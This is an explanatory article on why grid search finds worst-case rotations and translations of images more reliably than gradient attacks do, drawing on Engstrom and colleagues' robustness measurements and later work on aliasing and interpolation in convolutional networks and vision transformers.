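# Why grid search beats gradient attacks for worst-case rotations and translations

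## What is a worst-case rotation or translation, and how is one searched for?

A worst-case rotation or translation (shift) of a picture is the one, within set limits, on which an image classifier does worst. Researchers search for these transformations to measure a classifier's robustness, meaning how often its answer stays right when an adversary picks the change. For small changes to individual pixel values, the standard search method follows the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error rises fastest, and it works well. For rotations and translations, gradient attacks are weak, and grid search, which tries evenly spaced angles and shifts, beats them by a wide margin.

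### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, and predicts the label with the highest probability. The classifiers in this literature are neural networks. Three datasets recur: MNIST, 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes; and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with a thousand labels.

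A loss function turns the classifier's probabilities into one number, which is high when the correct label gets little probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. This loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

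An adversarial example is an altered image x′ that looks like the original x to a person but that the classifier labels differently. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) count x′ as adversarial only if the classifier labelled x correctly. This is sensible because a mislabelled original is an error even without an attack.

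The awkward part of the definition is "looks like". Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, the study behind most of the measurements on this subject, note that a rigorous definition would have to capture human perception, and that earlier work mostly settled for a stand-in. The stand-in is an ℓp norm of the difference between the two images:

$$\|x-x'\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |x_i-x'_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

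Here i runs over all the pixel values. With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓp-bounded attacker may change the pixels in any way that keeps this distance below some limit ε.

Two images that are close in an ℓp norm look alike, but the converse fails, and rotations and shifts are the standard counterexample. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered one photograph of Einstein in several ways and computed the mean squared error of each version, which is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of pixels. Visible random noise and heavy JPEG compression each gave an error of 309. Slight rotations, which barely reduced perceived quality, gave 577 and 590. Small sideways shifts gave 871 and 873, nearly three times the error for noise.

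This happens because the ℓp formula compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other image. Wang and Bovik point out that reordering the pixels of both images in the same way leaves every ℓp distance between them unchanged. If a white pen stroke one pixel wide on a black background, with pixel values from 0 to 1, is shifted sideways by one pixel, the pixels under the old stroke drop from 1 to 0, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. In *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, an earlier workshop version of the same work, Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. The one-pixel shift far exceeds that limit, though any reader would still recognize the stroke as the same.

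Pixel distance also no longer distinguishes between transformations once the object has moved far enough. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example with two transformed versions of a shape, one with a slight vertical shift and the other with a large shift and a large rotation. Neither overlaps the original, so both are equally far from it in ℓ2 distance.

As far as Engstrom and colleagues know, Fawzi and Frossard were also the first to observe that small rotations and translations fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They looked for the smallest transformation that changes the predicted label, allowing scaling as well as rotation and translation. For a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the altered image was hardly distinguishable from the original when the image had average robustness or worse. Engstrom and colleagues instead fix limits on the transformation first, then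 ask whether any transformation within those limits makes the classifier fail.

### The transformation and its limits

Three transformation parameters describe the change: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. Put the origin at the centre of the image. The pixel at position (u, v) then moves to

$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v$$

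The four sine and cosine coefficients form a rotation matrix, which turns the image about its centre. The shift vector (δu, δv) then moves the turned image horizontally and vertically. With θ = 30° and a shift of (3, −2), the pixel at (10, 0) first goes to (8.66, 5) and then to (11.66, 3). Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, points out that rotating about any other point also shifts the image, which can push much of the object out of the frame.

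Since 11.66 is not a whole number, the program needs a rule for values between pixels. Engstrom and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, in the form that Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, built for use inside neural networks. The computation runs backwards: for each pixel of the new image, the program works out the point (a, b) of the old image from which its value should come, and takes a weighted average of the four pixels around that point. The pixel in column m and row n gets the weight

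$$\max(0,\,1-|a-m|)\cdot\max(0,\,1-|b-n|)$$

so that nearer pixels count for more. A point a quarter of the way between two columns and halfway between two rows gives weights of 0.375 to each pixel in the nearer column and 0.125 to each in the farther one. Where the point falls outside the old image, the program fills in black.

Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image width in each direction. The shift limit is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels on their 299 × 299 ImageNet images, which is closer to 8%. These limits are a convention, and they are the threat model for nearly everything that follows. Thirty degrees is the angle between neighbouring hour marks on a clock face, and few people would overlook a rotation that large. It also moves the outer pixels much further than the shift does. On MNIST, a pixel 14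 places from the centre moves about 7 pixels.

The limits are justified because a person would still name the object correctly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish changes that no human could detect from changes that only preserve the content of the picture, and a 30° turn is clearly the second kind. Rotations and translations can also occur without an attacker, when the camera is tilted or the object is off centre.

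With y for the correct label, 𝓛 for the loss and T(x; δu, δv, θ) for the transformed image, the search for the worst case becomes a maximisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\,y\big)\quad\text{with } (\delta u,\delta v,\theta)\text{ inside the limits}$$

The attacker wants a wrong label and uses the loss as a surrogate, but a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong label. Suppose one transformation leaves a probability of 0.45 on the correct label and puts 0.50 on a wrong one. The classifier errs, with a loss of 0.80. Another transformation leaves 0.40 on the correct label and spreads the rest thinly over nine others. The loss is higher, 0.92, but the prediction is right. Barbany Mayor therefore defines "worst" so that any misclassification outranks any correct prediction, and the loss decides between two candidates only when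 both are misclassified or both are classified correctly.

### Three searches

The first-order attack follows the gradient. For a rotation and a shift it runs like this:

1. Pick a random angle and two random shifts inside the limits.
2. Transform the image, run the classifier on it, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the three parameters.
3. Move the parameters a small step in the direction in which the loss rises.
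4. If a parameter has left its range, project it back. An angle of 30.4° becomes 30°.
5. Return to step 2, until the steps run out.

Engstrom and colleagues take 200 steps, with a step size of 0.01 times the parameter range. A full-length step would be 0.6° of rotation and, on the small images, 0.06 pixels of translation, so 200 of them could cross the whole range twice. The procedure is usually called projected gradient descent, although this version performs gradient ascent.

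Computing the gradient in step 2 takes some care, because the angle affects the loss only by way of the pixels. Ordinary backpropagation, the method that also trains the network, gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss. Bilinear interpolation supplies the next link. Slide the sampling point a little to the right, and the new pixel value changes in proportion to the difference between the right-hand and left-hand neighbours. With 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, a slide of 0.1 pixel adds 0.06. The rotation formula then tells how far each sampling point slides when the angle changes. Multiplying the links and adding up over all pixels i, with Vᵢ for the value of a new pixel and (aᵢ, bᵢ) for its sampling point, gives

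$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta}=\sum_i\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial V_i}\left(\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial a_i}\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial b_i}\frac{\partial b_i}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

and likewise for the two shifts. If the program copied the nearest pixel instead of averaging, a tiny turn would usually change nothing at all and the gradient would be zero almost everywhere. Even the bilinear rule has kinks where a sampling point crosses from one pixel to the next. Jaderberg and colleagues use sub-gradients at those points, which amounts to taking the slope on one side.

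The pixel-space attack that Doldo and colleagues describe uses the same loop. Its variables are the changes to each pixel value, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and each step moves every variable up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of its gradient. The loop isn't guaranteed to find the global maximum in either setting, because the loss landscape is non-concave and the search may end at a lower local maximum. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the hope that a local maximum lies close to the global one.

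Grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced parameter values, without using the gradient, and keeps one that makes the classifier fail, if there is one. Engstrom and colleagues use 5 values for each shift and 31 for the angle, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 transformed copies of each image. The grid includes the end points of each range, so neighboring values are 2° apart in angle and, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.5 pixels apart in each shift. The workshop version used a finer grid of every whole-pixel shift and 100 angles, or 4,900 combinations. Both grids are small enough to search because there are only three parameters. A grid over the pixels themselves, with only two values for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, would have 2⁷⁸⁴ points, a number with 237 digits.

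Worst-of-k takes even less computation. It samples k transformations independently and uniformly at random from the allowed range, and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. Engstrom and colleagues mostly set k = 10. With k = 1 this is a single random transformation, and as k grows the result approaches that of an exhaustive search.

How often worst-of-k succeeds follows from one number per image: the fraction p of the allowed transformations that fool the classifier. A single draw misses with probability 1 − p, all k draws miss with probability (1 − p)^k, and so the chance of at least one hit is

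$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If 20% of the transformations fool the classifier on some image, one random draw succeeds 20% of the time and ten draws succeed 89% of the time. If 1% do, ten draws succeed just under 10% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the fraction of transformations that fool the classifier, whether those transformations are clustered or scattered.

The searches also require different access to the classifier. A first-order attack needs the network's architecture and weights because it computes a gradient through every layer. Grid search and worst-of-k need only the classifier's outputs on images the attacker chooses, so they work even when the attacker can query the system but not inspect it. The predicted label is enough to tell whether an attempt succeeded, but ranking failed attempts by loss also requires the predicted probabilities.

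### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed transformation. No attack measures it directly. An image is not robust if an attack finds a transformation that fools the classifier, but if the attack finds none, the image may be robust or the attack may have missed one. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a description of an evaluation tool, makes the same distinction. The accuracy left after an attack therefore includes both the robust images and those for which the attack missed a fooling transformation, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

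Suppose a classifier labels 93 of 100 test images correctly and is robust on 30 of those. One attack fools it on 40 of the other 63, which leaves an accuracy of 53%. A second attack fools it on 60, which leaves 33%. Both figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy of 30%, and the lower one is more informative. Combining the attacks, by counting an image as fooled if either one succeeds, can lower the bound but never raise it. If the first attack fooled the classifier on two images that the second missed, the combined figure would be 31%.

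A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for pixel-space robustness, warns that an unsuitable method or a badly chosen step size can have this effect. Certified methods, which prove that no allowed change alters the label, instead give lower bounds on robustness, and these are often far too low.

Grid accuracy is also an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If the only transformations that fool the model on an image lie between grid points, the search misses them and the image counts as robust. Engstrom and colleagues treat exhaustive enumeration as the ground truth, which is a reasonable convention for comparing attacks.

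## How much weaker are gradient attacks than grid search?

Engstrom and colleagues found that grid search lowers a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92.62% to 2.80%. Two hundred steps of gradient ascent lower it only to 62.69%, and choosing the worst of ten random transformations lowers it to 20.13%. They ran the same attacks on thirteen classifiers across three datasets, and on every one, gradient ascent was the weakest attack and grid search the strongest.

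### Thirteen classifiers, five accuracies

The MNIST experiments use a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the image. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments use residual networks (ResNets), in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The ImageNet network is ResNet-50, a common reference model at the time.

The classifiers for each dataset differ only in their training. Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet includes random cropping, which shifts the images a little, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained "no crop" versions without it. They trained the "ℓ∞-trained" networks on images altered by a pixel-space gradient attack. For "augmented 30°", they randomly rotated and shifted every training image within the attacker's limits. For "augmented 40°", they widened the training range to rotations of up to 40° and shifts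 of up to about 13% of the image width, but the attacker's limits are the same for every classifier.

The table gives the percentage of test images that each classifier still labels correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Classifier | Natural | One random | First-order | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 98.65 | 88.02 | 81.23 | 51.18 | 1.20 |
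| MNIST, augmented 30° | 99.53 | 99.35 | 98.78 | 98.33 | 95.79 |
| MNIST, augmented 40° | 99.34 | 99.31 | 98.74 | 98.49 | 96.95 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, no crop | 90.34 | 54.64 | 52.27 | 15.04 | 1.86 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 80.21 | 58.33 | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented 30° | 90.02 | 90.92 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.90 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented 40° | 88.83 | 91.18 | 85.48 | 80.47 | 61.69 |
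| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet, no crop | 70.81 | 59.09 | 55.93 | 35.52 | 16.52 |
| ImageNet, augmented 30° | 65.96 | 68.60 | 66.05 | 50.62 | 32.90 |
| ImageNet, augmented 40° | 66.19 | 67.58 | 66.14 | 51.11 | 33.86 |

The three standard classifiers are more accurate under the gradient attack than under grid search, by 60 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 54 on MNIST and 32 on ImageNet. Grid search lowers the standard CIFAR-10 network's natural accuracy by 89.8 points, while the gradient attack lowers it by 29.9, a third as much. The drop from the gradient attack is 29% of the drop from grid search on ImageNet and 27% on MNIST. The worst-of-10 attack causes 81% of the drop from grid search on CIFAR-10, 63% on ImageNet and 35% on MNIST.

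The gradient attack misses most of the errors that grid search finds, even on the augmented MNIST networks. These networks make few errors under any of the attacks, so the error rates differ by only about three percentage points. On the 30° version, the classifier errs on 1.2% of images under the gradient attack and 4.2% under grid search.

### What do 200 gradient steps add to a random start?

Engstrom and colleagues report accuracy under random transformations in one table and under first-order attacks in another. Comparing the two makes the gradient attack look worse than comparing it with grid search does. The attack starts from a random transformation, so the "one random" column roughly gives the accuracy before its first step. On the standard ImageNet network, that accuracy is 63.39%, and 200 steps lower it by about a quarter of a point, to 63.12%.

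On the standard CIFAR-10 network, accuracy is 62.69% after the attack, slightly higher than the 60.93% at its starting point. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, random draws move such a figure by about half a point, so the 1.76-point gap is probably more than luck. An attack that increases the loss can still end up weaker than its starting point, because a higher loss doesn't guarantee a wrong label. If a run counts only its last point, an image that was misclassified at the start may be classified correctly at the transformation reached 200 steps later.

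The gradient clearly helps in two rows, lowering accuracy from a random start by 14 points on the standard MNIST network and by 25 points on the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network (58.33% to 33.24%). The attack is therefore not simply broken, as one might suspect from the standard CIFAR-10 row alone. Ten random draws still do better in both cases. ℓ∞ training does not help the attack in general. On MNIST it halves the gain over a random start, from 14 points to 7, and leaves the widest gap in the table, with accuracy at 81.23% after the gradient attack and 1.20% after the grid search.

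The augmented ImageNet networks are the most extreme case. The 30° version classifies 65.96% of unmodified images correctly and 66.05% of images after the gradient attack, while grid search lowers its accuracy to 32.90%. Leaving an image unmodified is one of the allowed transformations, so robust accuracy can't exceed 65.96%, and the gradient attack's upper bound of 66.05% adds no information. The attack starts at a disadvantage because this network is more accurate on randomly transformed images (68.60%) than on unmodified ones. The gradient steps reduce accuracy by about 2.5 points from that starting point.

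### The cost of each attack

One possible explanation for the gradient attack's weaker results is that it used less computation. We can check this by counting forward passes, each of which is one run of the classifier on one image. Grid search needs 775 forward passes and worst-of-10 needs ten. Each gradient step needs a forward pass followed by a backward pass.

A backward pass usually takes between one and two times as much compute as a forward pass. In training it is nearer two, because the program also computes a gradient for every weight, a step an attacker can skip. Engstrom and colleagues report that training on the worst of ten random transformations is roughly six times slower than standard training. It takes ten forward passes and one backward pass per image instead of one of each, so the slowdown would be 11/2, or 5.5, if both kinds of pass took the same compute, and 12/3, or 4,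 if a backward pass took twice as much. Equal compute fits better, which makes 200 gradient steps equivalent to about 400 forward passes, with 600 as a cautious upper figure.

Engstrom and colleagues also ran two smaller grid searches, one over 31 angles with no shift and one over 25 positions with no rotation.

| Search | Cost in forward passes | CIFAR-10, standard | ImageNet, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
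| One random transformation | 1 | 60.93 | 63.39 |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 20.13 | 47.83 |
| Grid, shifts only | 25 | 66.17 | 60.42 |
| Grid, rotations only | 31 | 24.71 | 44.98 |
| First-order, 200 steps | 400–600 | 62.69 | 63.12 |
| Full grid | 775 | 2.80 | 31.42 |

The full grid uses 1.3 to 1.9 times as much compute as the gradient attack. That can't explain why it wins, because the rotations-only grid uses less than a tenth as much compute as the gradient attack and still beats it on all thirteen classifiers, even though the gradient attack can also use shifts and the grid tries only 31 rotations. The shifts-only grid beats the gradient attack on ten of the thirteen. The exceptions are the standard MNIST network, the standard CIFAR-10 network and the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network.

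The gradient attack compares even worse on elapsed time. Its steps have to run one after another, since each begins where the last one ended, whereas the points of a grid are independent and can go through the classifier in batches. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) say in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* that a graphics processor takes only marginally longer to process a batch than a single image.

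### What the comparison leaves open

Every image that the grid search fooled would stay fooled if the experiment were redesigned, but the first-order attack's result depends on how well the attack was run. Engstrom and colleagues used one random start per image and one step size, and a better version might well fool more images. The first change to try would be several random starts. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, though, the improved attack would have to fool another 43% of the test images to match ten random draws.

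The searches do not depend on pushing part of the object out of the frame to succeed. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by surrounding the images with a black border wide enough that nothing is lost, and training new networks on the bordered images. The standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy is then 25.51% under worst-of-10 and 6.55% under grid search, and the ImageNet figures are 29.51% and 15.38%. The paper gives no first-order result for bordered images, so it does not show whether lost content affects the gap between the attacks.

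The reported accuracies are also unlikely to be reliable to two decimal places. In an appendix comparing ways of filling the empty corners, the standard CIFAR-10 network has a grid accuracy of 8.08% with black filling, but 2.80% in the main table. The set-up is supposedly the same, and Engstrom and colleagues don't explain the difference. Both numbers are more than 50 percentage points below the first-order result.

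The age of the comparison is a more serious limitation. Engstrom and colleagues published the final version in 2019, and all thirteen classifiers are convolutional networks from that period. None is a vision transformer, a now-common design that splits an image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. The comparison also covers only one set of limits on rotation and shift size, and it tests the first-order attack only with rotation and shifts combined.

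### Later comparisons

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) used the same 775-point grid and confirmed that it finds the most adversarial examples. Later comparisons are scarcer, and a limited literature search found none from 2025 or 2026 that repeated all three attacks on image classifiers, though one may exist.

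Part of the reason may be that later researchers considered the matter settled. Wang and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues' finding that gradient ascent performs poorly, and they leave it out of their own tests, which compare random sampling, grid search and GeoRobust, their own gradient-free search. Their results show that newer designs remain vulnerable. They tested eighteen ImageNet classifiers, several of them vision transformers, against rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and 10% changes in size. The accuracy of the best model, a large BEiT, fell from 85.6% to 65.6%, and that of a Swin transformer fell from 80.2% to 34.6%. It is unknown how well a gradient attack would have done on these models. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), which measures the adversarial accuracy of vision transformers under small translations, covers crops offset by at most six pixels in either direction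 along each axis. This gives only 169 possible offsets, few enough to try them all.

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) is the one recent comparison that includes a gradient attack. It tests a system that works out an aircraft's position from a photograph of the runway. A neural network marks the runway's four corners, and a geometric solver computes the position from them. The attacker rotates the image, as if the aircraft were banking, and tries to push the position error above 1,000 metres. The gradient attack is APGD, a variant of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, which removes one weakness of the older experiment.

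Across 100 images, with rotation limits from ±2° to ±30°, APGD did no better than random search, and GeoRobust beat both at every limit. When the attacker could also change the contrast, APGD did worse than random search. With rotations of up to 10° and moderate contrast changes, APGD's median error levelled off at around 500 metres, so lack of time was not what held it back. GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image. Theau and Ducoffe also looked for the smallest rotation limit at which each attack makes 90% of the images fail. For photographs taken within 2,600 metres of the runway, GeoRobust needed a limit of about 15°. At most distances, APGD did not reach 90% even at 45°, the largest limit tested.

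It is uncertain how far this carries over to classifiers, because the system outputs a position rather than a label and the transformations don't include shifts. Gradient attacks also face a problem specific to this system, because Theau and Ducoffe set the error to a flat 5,000 metres when the network misses the runway altogether. A search can find that jump by landing on it, but the slope beforehand gives no sign of it. They also had to replace the usual solver with a differentiable one. They attribute APGD's failure to the shape of the loss rather than to this substitute, because the two solvers have similar median errors (201 and 238 metres on the network's own corner points). But that comparison doesn't test whether the substitute's gradients are any good, and its answers were far off on some images.

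The best evidence for gradient attacks comes from *TSS* (2020), a paper on proving classifiers robust to transformations, which also reports attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50. The attacks only rotate the images, by up to 30° either way. The network correctly classifies 74.4% of the 500 ImageNet test images when they are unmodified. Trying ten random angles per image lowers accuracy to 47.8%, while projected gradient descent from ten random starts lowers it to 39.6%. With 100 random angles and 100 starts, the accuracies are 40.0% and 37.0%, so the gradient attack's lead falls from 41 images to 15.

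Comparing the attacks by number of starts makes the gradient attack look more efficient than it is, because each of its starts takes several steps and every step needs a forward and a backward pass. Ten gradient starts did about as well as 100 random angles (39.6% against 40.0%), so the gradient attack saves computation only if each run takes less computation than ten forward passes. For changes of size, its advantage shrinks from 4.6 points at ten starts to 0.2 at 100. The gradient helps far more with photometric changes. When the attacker varies only brightness and contrast, ten random draws reduce the ResNet-50's accuracy to 20.8%, while ten gradient starts reduce it to 1.8%.

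*TSS* also attacks a smoothed version of the network, which classifies each image by a vote over many randomly altered copies. Here the order reverses, with accuracy at 37.8% under 100 random angles and 39.4% under the gradient attack. *TSS* conjectures that the gradient attack, while raising the cross-entropy, sometimes moves into a region where the classifier is right. This explanation would also fit the standard CIFAR-10 row.

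## What does the loss look like as an image is rotated and shifted?

Engstrom and colleagues attribute the gradient attack's weakness to the shape of the loss. They plotted the loss of a few images against the angle and the horizontal shift, and saw many low peaks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and large flat areas on MNIST. They did not trace the cause of this unevenness. Other experiments show that subsampling, the step in which a network discards part of its intermediate results, is one cause. It is less certain how much interpolation and image borders contribute.

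### The plotted landscapes

The plots show one random image per dataset in the main text and four per dataset in an appendix, so at most fifteen images in all. The height of the surface is the cross-entropy loss, and the two horizontal axes are the rotation angle and the left-right shift, within the attacker's limits. The plots have no axis for the vertical shift.

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet plots have many separate peaks, many of them low, so an uphill path may not lead to the highest point as it would in a concave landscape. The MNIST plots have fewer peaks but large regions where the loss hardly changes. A confident classifier can produce such a region, because when the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, the loss rises only from 0.0001 to 0.001. Barbany Mayor later illustrated the same problem by plotting the loss for three more random MNIST images over the same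 two parameters.

This is a small sample, and Engstrom and colleagues neither count the peaks nor report their heights, so "many" and "low" are judgements made by eye. The plots leave out the vertical shift, but one bumpy slice still proves that the full three-parameter landscape of that image is non-concave, because a concave function is concave on every slice. The full landscape may have a different number of peaks, since the loss at an apparent peak in the plot may still increase with a vertical shift.

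### Which transformations fool the classifier?

Engstrom and colleagues also tested which rotations fool each classifier, using 50 random images per dataset and 31 angles per image, spaced 2° apart. They report that the angles that fool a classifier do not form one contiguous block. For example, a classifier may misclassify an image at 10° and 18° but classify it correctly at 14°.

A gap in the row can appear even when the loss isn't rugged. If a classifier is right about an upright picture but wrong beyond 20° either way, the fooling angles form two blocks, though the loss may simply rise on both sides of a single minimum. Gaps on one side of upright are stronger evidence of a rugged loss, because the highest wrong label's score, relative to the correct label's, must rise, fall and rise again. Engstrom and colleagues don't say how many of the gaps are on one side.

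They also measured the share of grid points that fool the classifier for each image it labels correctly when unmodified. They conclude that only a few transformations fool it on most images, but that at least 20% of the grid points (155 of 775) do so on a significant fraction of images. On MNIST, that fraction is about 10%.

A rough calculation from the accuracy figures shows that that summary fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10. The standard CIFAR-10 network classifies 60.93% of randomly transformed images correctly, so it gets 39.07% wrong. Even if it misclassified the 7.38% of images that it gets wrong unmodified under every transformation, it would still have to misclassify the remaining images under 34% of transformations on average. The same calculation gives at least 17% for the standard ImageNet network and 5% for the MNIST one. The share must also vary widely between images. If it were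 39% for every CIFAR-10 image, accuracy on the worst of ten random transformations would be below 1%, but it is 20.13%.

### Subsampling inside the network

A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so shifting the image by one pixel also shifts the layer's output, called a feature map, by one pixel. A network that then averages the map over all positions should give the same answer for both images. Azulay and Weiss (2018) explain in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that subsampling breaks this argument. Most networks subsample at several points, keeping only some of the values in the map, typically every second one in each direction, and which values they keep depends on where the object lies.

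*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example with max-pooling, which splits a signal into pairs and keeps the larger value of each. The signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. After a shift of one place, every pair contains a 1, so the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. Signal-processing engineers call this aliasing. The samples are too far apart to represent the fine detail, so it appears as a false coarse pattern.

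The effect grows with depth because the subsampling factors multiply. Azulay and Weiss put the total factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, an ImageNet network. Its output is guaranteed to stay the same only when the horizontal and vertical shifts are both multiples of 60 pixels, which is true of one in 3,600 whole-pixel shifts.

Zhang plotted the predicted probability of the correct class as an image moves sideways, and the curves jump up and down. The loss depends only on this probability, so each curve in effect shows how the loss changes along one direction. He selected the images, so the curves don't show how common such jumps are. Azulay and Weiss measured how often predictions change on 1,000 random ImageNet images by moving each one a single pixel, without searching for a harmful direction. When the picture filled the frame, one version of ResNet-50 changed its predicted label 14% of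 the time and another 6%. When they shrank the picture and placed it on a black background, the figures were 29% and 20%.

Two experiments isolate the network's own contribution. On CIFAR-10, Zhang shifted images by whole pixels and wrapped pixels that left one edge around to the opposite edge, so none were interpolated or lost. A network trained without shifted images gave two random shifts of the same picture the same label only 88.1% of the time. Blurring the feature maps before each subsampling step, known as anti-aliasing, raised this agreement to 98.1% with the strongest filter. Azulay and Weiss removed all subsampling from a small CIFAR-10 network. Its predictions then stayed exactly the same under shifts, and its accuracy remained about 80%.

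The case is weaker for rotation, which these two experiments leave out. Zhang's test on short ImageNet clips includes it. Between successive frames of a slowly rotating picture, a standard ResNet-50 changes its label 6.79% of the time, and an anti-aliased one 5.67%. For sliding pictures, the rates are 4.86% and 3.78%. Anti-aliasing therefore prevents about a sixth of the label changes under rotation and a little over a fifth under translation.

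Part of the remainder may still be aliasing, because blurring doesn't fully prevent it in a network with non-linear layers. Azulay and Weiss show this by blurring a single spike and then subsampling by two. The result is 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of the spike and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the neighbouring one. Both add up to 8, so their averages are the same. But if the next layer sets every value below 5 to zero, the sums become 0 and 6.

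Azulay and Weiss also found a cause in the training data. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, and networks learn to ignore small shifts mainly in pictures of that kind. A one-pixel shift almost never changes the predicted label of test images that closely resemble the training images, but it changes the label of the least typical images almost 30% of the time. A photograph rotated by 25° is also atypical, so the loss may be rougher far from upright, but Azulay and Weiss didn't test rotated images.

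Later work supports the aliasing explanation for shifts. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) achieves perfect invariance to wrap-around shifts by changing only how the network subsamples. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) also removes aliasing from the non-linear layers, which extends the invariance to fractions of a pixel and makes the network more robust to adversarial translations.

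Newer models are still sensitive to small shifts. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the internal representation of about 40% of test images in models such as open-CLIP and DINO-v2, which were then state of the art. *Alias-Free ViT* reports that vision transformers are more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the transformers' grid of non-overlapping patches as a separate source of aliasing.

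Experiments by Zhang and by Azulay and Weiss show that subsampling makes a network's output jump under small shifts, but they did not plot the loss over angle and shift together. It is unknown how many of the peaks in Engstrom and colleagues' plots are due to subsampling.

### Blur from interpolation

Bilinear interpolation blurs an image by an amount that depends on the fraction of a pixel by which the image moves. Take a white stroke one pixel wide on a black background and shift it sideways by a fraction t of a pixel. Its brightness is now split between two columns, with values 1 − t and t. The sum of the squared values, a simple measure of sharpness, is

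$$(1-t)^2+t^2$$

This value is 1 at a whole-pixel position, 0.625 a quarter of the way to the next and 0.5 halfway, then rises back to 1. If the classifier's loss depends on sharpness, the loss should rise and fall once per pixel, or six times across the range of shifts on CIFAR-10. The blur is a defect of the interpolation method. *Analysis of Artifacts in Subpixel Remote Sensing Image Registration* notes that sampling theory allows a signal to be reconstructed perfectly if the original samples are close enough together.

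Researchers encountered this problem earlier in image registration, the task of aligning two pictures of the same scene. *Interpolation artifacts in sub-pixel image registration* (2009) shows that some widely used interpolation methods can create several local optima in the energy of the shifted image, which can carry over to alignment scores such as the sum of squared differences. The same effect is plausible for a classifier's loss, but this remains a conjecture because that loss is a different function. Rotation probably weakens the effect, since different parts of the image move by different fractions of a pixel and the resulting fluctuations partly cancel.

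Classifiers also fail without this blur. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues used a grid with five shifts along each axis, spaced 12 pixels apart. Without rotation, these shifts move the image by whole pixels, so interpolation leaves the pixel values unchanged. The standard network's accuracy over these 25 positions still falls from 75.96% to 60.42%.

### Black corners and lost content

A rotation pushes the corners of an image out of the frame and leaves black gaps, and a shift does the same along one or two sides. The classifier may fail because part of the object is missing, or because the black areas are unlike anything in its training images.

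Missing content can't be the main reason, because grid search still reduces the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 6.55% in Engstrom and colleagues' black-border ("black canvas") test. On ImageNet, adding the border lowers accuracy from 31.42% to 15.38% under grid search and from 63.39% to 46.59% under one random transformation.

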